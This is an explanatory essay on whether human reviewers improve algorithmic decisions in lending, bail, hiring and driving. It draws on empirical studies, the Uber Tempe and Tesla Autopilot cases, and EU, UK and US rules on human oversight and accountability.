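High average accuracy can hide bad decisions in unusual cases. Suppose 20 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are self-employed. The program gets half of those 20 wrong and 1% of the other 980, which makes about 20 errors in all. It is 98% accurate overall but no better than chance for self-employed applicants.

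### Outcomes nobody sees

An organisation usually sees only the result of the choice it made. Lenders and employers, for example, don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid the loan or done the job well.

It is hard to compare a person's decisions with a machine's when outcomes are known only for the cases the person approved, even if the records are complete. Suppose a loan officer approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, a rate of 5%. An analyst then runs a program on the same files, and it also approves 700. The officer and the program both approve 600 of the same people, 24 of whom default. The officer refused the other 100 people the program approved, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

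The comparison depends on the 100 applicants who never got a loan because the officer refused them. If the analyst leaves them out, the program's default rate is 24 in 600, or 4%, and the program looks better than the officer. But the officer may have had good reasons that aren't in the file, such as an employer that had closed. If 20 of the 100 would have defaulted, the program's rate is 44 in 700, or 6.3%, and the officer is better.

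At a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Jailed defendants can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so court records don't show what they would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem using more than half a million cases from New York City, where cases reach judges more or less by chance and some judges release far more people than others. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and let an algorithm choose which of them to detain until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared whether the algorithm or the stricter judge had picked the riskier people. Their wider simulation suggested that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing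 missed dates.

These are large effects, but they come from a simulation that compares judges alone with an algorithm alone. The simulation doesn't show what happens when a judge sees the algorithm's advice and can ignore it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received algorithmic recommendations in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. They could not observe whether detained defendants would have offended or missed court if released. Under the extreme assumptions that none or all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

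To narrow this down, they extrapolated. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for everyone below that score, including those in jail. The method works because chance largely determines which judge gets a case within a given shift, so each judge faces similar defendants. It also assumes that the trend continues at higher release rates. Many judges released nearly everyone at most scores, so the extrapolation is short, and other ways of fitting the line gave similar results.

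### The person, the machine and both together

To judge a human reviewer's contribution, we need to know how well the person does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. A study that compares only people with and without a machine's help can easily mislead. The help may raise their accuracy from 55% to 69%, but if the machine alone would have scored 73%, adding the reviewer lowers accuracy.

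Those are real figures. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three results. Two of their examples come from the same research team, which used the same interface and the same pool of participants for both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
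| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, adding people made the results less accurate than the AI's alone. In the bird task, adding people cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

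The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measures differences in standard deviations (g) so that it can pool different kinds of score. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it don't.

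These results call for caution because they varied greatly between experiments and came mostly from set tasks with volunteers, some of them students or online workers. The standard for comparison was the better of two noisy scores, which makes it slightly too hard to beat. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to distinguish it from chance.

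The experiments also predate current models. If AI now outperforms people at more of these tasks, and people still use its advice in the same way, more tasks will now resemble the hotel review task rather than the bird task.

Some newer results on AI-assisted reviewers are encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for courts that handle debt claims. A default judgment is a ruling against somebody who didn't respond to the claim, so no opponent points out defects in the creditor's papers. Across 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by over 25%. The cases contained few defects, so the effect on catching them is much less certain than the gain in overall accuracy. These figures compare reviewers with and without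 the assistant, so they don't show whether the reviewers did better than the AI could have done alone.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

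Suppose the machine gets 2 of 100 cases wrong, and the reviewer catches half of these errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 1 error but introduces about 3 new ones (3% of 98). This raises the total from 2 errors to about 4, and the office also has to pay for the review.

The same reviewer is useful beside a worse machine:

| Machine's errors per 100 cases | Fixed by review | Spoiled by review | Errors afterwards |
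| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 12.4 |

This reviewer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the machine errs in about 5.7% of cases. A reviewer who reduced errors when an office bought its first program can therefore introduce more than they correct as the program improves, even if they do the job as well as before. To reduce errors with the machine that errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer would have to overturn no more than about 1% of correct decisions.

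Counting errors is only enough if they all cost the same. If M is the cost of an error the reviewer fixes, S the cost of one the reviewer introduces, and R the cost of reviewing a case, the condition becomes

e × c × M > (1 − e) × w × S + R.

Suppose the program issues fraud findings. A false finding costs an innocent person $1,000, and overturning a true one costs the agency $200. In every 100 findings, the reviewer corrects one false finding, which saves $1,000, and wrongly overturns an average of 2.94 true ones, which loses about $590. The review is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about $4 a case. If the two errors were equally costly, the review would do net harm even if it were free.

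An office can also choose which cases the reviewer sees. The lender whose program got 10 of its 20 self-employed applicants wrong could send only those 20 to an officer. At the same rates, the officer would correct 5 errors and introduce an average of 0.3 new ones, reducing the total from about 20 errors per 1,000 applications to about 15. Reviewing all 1,000 would raise the total to about 39.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalises this kind of selection with two cut-offs. The program accepts every case above the upper one, rejects every case below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. In its simulations, widening the middle band eventually brings almost no benefit. HIIG, a German research institute that studied credit lending, likewise considers human judgement most important in ambiguous cases. But cases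 that are ambiguous for the machine may be just as hard for people, and w could then be well above 3%. *Beyond accuracy* argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though its experiment didn't observe reviewers' decisions.

How often reviewers catch a program's errors can depend on the program. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who check whether face recognition software has wrongly matched photographs of two different people. At stricter security settings, the reviewers became progressively worse at catching the false matches that remained, presumably because those pairs of people look alike. The rate at which reviewers wrongly accepted matches also varied almost twofold between four commercial algorithms. An office that tests its reviewers with one program therefore can't assume they will catch errors at the same rate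 after it buys a better one.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired workers for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The data covered about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced, and many more hired before.

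The study measured the quality of hires mainly by how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms had paid for weeks of training. Giving managers applicants' test scores lengthened stays by about 25%.

They then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Output per hour, which was available for some of the firms, showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

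We can't observe how long the passed-over applicants would have stayed if they had been hired first. Some were hired a month or more later, however, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare them with the people hired first. Green applicants passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than that applicant, and yellow applicants passed over for a red applicant stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow applicant stayed only 4% longer, a difference too small to be sure of.

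The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned down an offer. The result held up in groups with plenty of green applicants, where this is less likely. But no firm hired on test results alone, so the study doesn't measure how well the test would do without managers. A manager whose exceptions are bad on average may still make some good ones, and the economists warn that banning exceptions could demoralise managers or waste what the better ones know. They also think discretion may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

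### The judges who beat the algorithm

The bail study provides more evidence about individual differences. Angelova and colleagues used 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

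A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency didn't count as a mistake. On this measure, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

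The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They detained more low-risk people, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

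A court could not let only these six judges override the algorithm, because the estimates are too imprecise to identify them. They resemble their colleagues in age, politics and experience, and the only noticeable difference is that they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could more easily teach every judge to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, as the economists suggest.

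Two features of the setting limit how far the result generalizes. The judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn from the defendant. The law there also allows them only one aim, preventing misconduct before trial. In sentencing or university admissions, where people pursue several aims, an override that looks like a mistake on one measure may serve another aim.

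### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Reviewers who trust the machine too much show automation bias, which lowers c, the share of errors they catch. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, unwarranted rejection, by overruling the machine when it is right, which raises w.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two older examples of automation bias. In a 1999 study, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked their instruments less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems should "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, but awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

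Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people want to use an algorithm and whether they can correct it. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test from nine facts about each pupil. Participants could take advice from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

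In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting participants adjust the model's advice didn't make the predictions better. Participants were less likely to adjust the advice when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, and they made smaller changes to it. One likely reason is that a model's predictions stay close to the usual result for a given profile, so its worst errors are for pupils with ordinary profiles but unusual results. The paper's subtitle mentions "decreasing accuracy", but the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant when the advice came from the model. The participants also had no information that the model lacked, no experience of American schools and no feedback, so they were in a very weak position to correct it. Sele and Chugunova say that whether human review helps on balance will depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to the inputs, and on how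 reliable the algorithm is.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether somebody was lying rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The model was right 90% of the time, but people who received its advice were right only 76% of the time. They must have overturned at least 16% of the model's correct answers, and as many as 27% if they caught all its errors. In particular, they rejected confident accusations of lying.

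That may be less foolish than it looks. Many people think calling an honest person a liar is worse than believing a liar, and a score that counts both errors equally makes their caution look like incompetence. But the better way to act on that view is to raise the model's threshold for labeling someone a liar, which would apply the same caution to everyone.

### Overseers and discrimination

European law relies on human overseers to prevent discrimination as well as errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether oversight prevents discrimination in a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

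The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. A "fair" program ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" program used them, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed. About a third had no program, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers explicitly warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

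The warning did not change how often participants followed the AI's advice. They followed it in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Each case was a choice between two people, so choosing at random would have matched the advice about 50% of the time. Participants often overruled the AI, so they were not simply approving its advice, but they overruled it no more often when it discriminated.

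The fair program reduced gender bias in the final choices but not bias by nationality, because participants could still override it in favour of their compatriots. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. That request is reasonable, because the generic programs were more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 91% to 92%, compared with 84.5% for the fair program), so someone who is paid for performance and warned about bias has received conflicting instructions.

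### What changes how people use advice

A heavier workload can lower the share of errors people catch, as it did for people who had to fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges. People can also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. So as a machine becomes more accurate and its errors become rarer, its reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

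Reviewers' decisions also depend on when they see the machine's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice impaired their judgements more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. An office can therefore ask reviewers to record a decision before seeing the machine's answer, but they then have to work through every case from the beginning, which uses up the time the machine was supposed to save.

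Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. The overseers in the European experiment saw how much each characteristic had counted towards an applicant's grade, but still didn't treat the discriminatory program differently. The court assistant may have worked better because it gave citations. A reviewer can check whether the debtor's address is on the cited page, whereas a list of weights only describes how the program reached its answer.

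Incentives can push reviewers towards the choice that is safest for them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges get less of the blame for a release that goes badly if an algorithm recommended it.

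Fear of public criticism can make judges follow an algorithm more closely, but it doesn't seem to improve their decisions or help them tell when the algorithm is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to normal, and defendants' misconduct had barely changed.

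### What a reviewer can add

Most of these studies give the reviewer a routine task, a fixed goal and little information beyond what the machine has. The case for reviewers is strongest when those conditions don't hold.

A person may know something the machine doesn't, as the best bail judges did. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more about when a guideline doesn't fit. If the extra information is easy to write down, an organisation can give it to the machine, and the person's advantage shrinks. The advantage lasts longer when someone has to ask for the facts, as when a compliance officer telephones a claimant about a gap in the records.

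People can also recognise situations that are new to the machine. A program trained on past loans has no examples of borrowers in a town whose only factory closed last week, but a loan officer may notice the closure. Studies of average accuracy tend to undervalue this kind of reviewer because such cases are rare and barely affect the average, even if they are disastrous.

An algorithm can predict its target accurately even when the target is the wrong one. The hiring test predicted how long people would stay, and the bail scores predicted misconduct. Neither measured what a job meant to an applicant or what a month in jail did to a defendant's children. A study that scores reviewers against the algorithm's own target counts every objection to that target as an error. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect used a risk score alongside their own judgement.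 *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% with the screeners and 20% for the algorithm alone. This is good evidence that the screeners changed who got investigated, but it doesn't show whether they protected children better.

The last advantage of human review is that one person who spots a faulty rule can stop the same mistake in thousands of cases, because the program applies its rules consistently. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a week and its program gets 2% of them wrong, all for the same reason. Each week a reviewer reads 100 cases picked at random, which contain two errors on average, and catches one. After a month the reviewer has about four files with the same error. If the office then fixes the rule, it prevents 200 wrong decisions every week,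 whereas correcting only the one error caught each week would hardly justify the reviewer's salary.

The reviewer will also have objected to about 12 correct decisions that month. Those mistakes do little harm if objections go to someone who looks for a pattern before anything is changed, since mistaken objections are less likely than correct ones to share a cause. The reviewer can work outside the loop, reading the files after the decisions have gone out, provided the office can still reverse them.

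The arrangement depends on someone collecting the objections and having the power to change the rule. Otherwise the office may correct each case but keep the rule, as happened with Robodebt.

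## Who answers for a decision nobody approved

A possible reason to keep a reviewer who catches few errors is that somebody has to answer for the decisions. If a program sends a loan refusal by itself, staff may tell the applicant only that the system decided. A loan officer's signature on the refusal at least lets the applicant find out whom to question, but it helps only if the officer can explain the decision and somebody can make them do so.

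### Accountability, blame, liability and explanation

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, who can be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences have to be possible, but the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister.

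Explanation, blame and legal liability are all parts of accountability, and a person affected by a decision can get any one of them without the others. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses loans because its program misreads payslips. The lender can give an explanation by publishing a description of the program, but that doesn't let anyone question the lender about the errors. Newspaper readers may blame the officer whose name is on the letters without asking what the officer was able to see. The lender may also meet its legal liability by paying compensation in a private settlement, and never say what went wrong.

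Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders can't tell who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member, or each person for their own contribution. He considers the last option the fairest, but it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside. Automation involves more people in the decision, such as the supplier's engineers and the analyst who chose the cut-off.

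### The argument for a signature

The argument that a person in the loop preserves accountability runs:

1. A particular person approved the decision.
2. That person could have refused it.
3. So that person can fairly be required to explain it and bear the consequences.

Holding the person who approves a decision responsible for it is reasonable when that person is a loan officer who has the file, enough time and the authority to say no, but not when they are a clerk who approves decisions without seeing the file. Even the loan officer can answer only for their own part. They can explain why they accepted a low score, but not why the program produced it, which the applicant also wants to know.

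The argument also doesn't show that an approver is *necessary*. A newspaper editor can answer for an article they never read, and a company can answer for a machine nobody was watching, if a law or contract gives them that duty beforehand.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know enough about what is happening and can control it. A machine that changes its own rules while in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap and thought society must either give up such machines or accept that ordinary ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

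One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. A lender that retrains its model every week without testing it can't know which applicants the next version will wrongly refuse, but it does know that untested versions will sometimes be wrong. This reply is weaker if the lender tested carefully and the error was unforeseeable. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but a law can still require the lender to explain the error and pay for it.

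The responsibility gap also explains less than one might expect. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system applied rules that people had written, so their errors were predictable. It was hard to hold anyone to account because many people had contributed to each system, an older difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that closer cooperation between people and machines makes this problem worse. They distinguish three arrangements by what the person can do to the program's result:

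| Arrangement | What the person can do | Loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | Stop the process, but not otherwise change the result | An officer can block a refusal |
| Endpoint action | Give one answer at the end, which becomes the result | An officer chooses between three offers |
| Involved interaction | Answer several questions, each of which can affect what the program does next | An officer judges the payslips, then a gap in employment, then the size of the loan |

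In the last arrangement, the program's questions reveal something about how it reached its result, but it's harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad one. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. They infer this from the structure of the process and have no measurements. Good records would reduce the difficulty, because an investigator could rerun the program with one of the officer's answers changed and see whether the loan was still refused. But a different answer might have led to different questions, and nobody knows how the officer would have answered those.

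### Elish's moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, while the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. In a 2019 article, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

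The metaphor could excuse operators who were careless. Blame also doesn't always fall on the nearest person. When a technician missed one of Knight Capital's servers, the SEC penalised the firm. So whether the metaphor fits a case depends on how much control the operator had and whether the other people who contributed also had to answer, not just on whether somebody blamed the operator.

### The death in Tempe

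On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The following times come mostly from the NTSB, which investigated the crash:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
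| --- | --- |
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking could not prevent it |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alarm |
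| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to do so. The system also never predicted Herzberg's path, and Fortune (2019) quotes investigators as saying that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The car had approached at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. At that speed, an alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 59 metres to stop, so Vasquez had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also ruled out fatigue, although Chiodo and colleagues list it among the failures.

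The summary of the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it lists are Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

The full NTSB report describes how Uber had made an operator's lapse more dangerous. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them. It had also removed the second operator who used to ride in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the remaining one. The investigators called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works.

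Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits the argument for a signature quite well. She could see the road, knew how to drive, had a brake pedal and probably had enough time to use it. It was fair to make her answer for looking at her phone. Elish's criticism applies to the division of blame, because Vasquez's lapse was a foreseeable result of the job Uber had designed, and none of the job's designers appeared in a criminal court.

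Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law didn't hold the company accountable in any form. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing. The NTSB's investigators also made Uber explain itself in public. But these forms of accountability were separate. The settlement was confidential, the NTSB can't punish anyone, and US law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages.

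### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami divided responsibility differently in 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

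McGee was on the loop, as a driver using a level 2 system is supposed to be. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

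The jury could find the driver mostly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay, because Florida civil law allows responsibility to be shared. The Arizona prosecutor had to decide only whether the evidence supported holding Uber criminally liable. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on which forum hears the case, and the two cases don't show that courts have become stricter with companies. The outcome also depends on what evidence is available. Tesla had said for years that it didn't have important data from the car, until an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose.

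### When a human reviewer changes the law that applies

In Europe, the law can treat a decision differently depending on whether a person took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

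An organisation could try to escape these duties by having someone click "approve". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, therefore insists that human involvement must be meaningful and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome (DLA Piper, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, 2026).

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related way of avoiding responsibility. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman seeking a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could question only the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

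The ruling puts the duty to explain on the body that has the explanation, a real gain for accountability. But "strongly" is a matter of degree. An applicant can't easily find out how much the score influenced a bank's employee, and the bank could make the score look less decisive by having staff add a sentence about income to every refusal. Chiodo and colleagues suggest involving the employee earlier and more often. That would help if the bank asked the employee meaningful questions, but they acknowledge that a bank that wanted a nominal reviewer could ask pointless ones.

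Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to make most significant decisions without a person. They must tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

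Lenders may now openly let a program decide, so they have less reason to pretend that their clerks do. But applicants have to object if they want a person to intervene, and many don't. Lenders still have some reason to exaggerate their clerks' role, because they must offer human intervention only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for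 AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In a 2022 article he reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of such algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and the evidence on reviewers who miss errors gives this claim considerable support. He also argued that if officials can say a person makes the final decision, they can adopt a program they would otherwise have had to reject as inaccurate or unfair, and then blame the reviewer when it fails.

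Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before they start. This would have been a good test for Michigan's fraud program, because an unanswered questionnaire would not have justified it.

Green's first argument is too broad if it means that reviewers never help, since the best bail judges did. Public review can also fail, as the Ombudsman's did with Robodebt. If a legislature dropped the requirement for a human reviewer before it had a working replacement, some people would have no protection. These objections don't refute Green's demand for evidence, which an agency can meet while keeping its reviewers.

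### The Homeland Security dispute

A current American dispute shows how a rule may not cover an AI system if a person reviews its output. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, which requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, train the staff who use it and let affected people appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

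The memorandum presumes that several of the Department of Homeland Security's tools are high-impact, but the department has told the public that they are not, on the grounds that its staff don't fully rely on the output. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that this is a loophole. Froude was giving a personal opinion and is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the administration in court.

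Froude's best example is a surveillance tower on the border. The tower's software detects moving objects, estimates whether each one is a person and alerts border agents. The department says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

The alert is plainly a principal basis for the decision to send agents to a place, because they may have no other reason to go there. The department has a better case that the alert is not a principal basis for an arrest, since an agent on the spot can see the person and ask questions. But Froude argues that even an encounter with the agents can seriously affect a migrant's rights. If so, the tower meets the memorandum's definition whether or not they then arrest anyone.

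She also claims more generally that people can't review an AI's output independently once they have seen it. That claim is too broad, because it would make every tool whose output anybody reads high-impact, and the word "principal" would be redundant. It would be more useful to ask what else the person knew and whether they would have made the same decision without the output. The department could answer that with records of alerts its agents rejected and the reasons they gave.

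The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption. Under Article 6, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does only preparatory work or doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The provider makes the first assessment and has an interest in finding its system exempt.

### Answering by role

These rules all depend on what a reviewer did, which outsiders can rarely see. A legislature can avoid the problem by deciding in advance who answers for a decision, whether or not that person approved it. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that somebody needs both the power to suspend a system and the duty to answer for it.

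Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required firms in British finance to give senior managers written responsibility for particular areas. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can penalise the manager if it can show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

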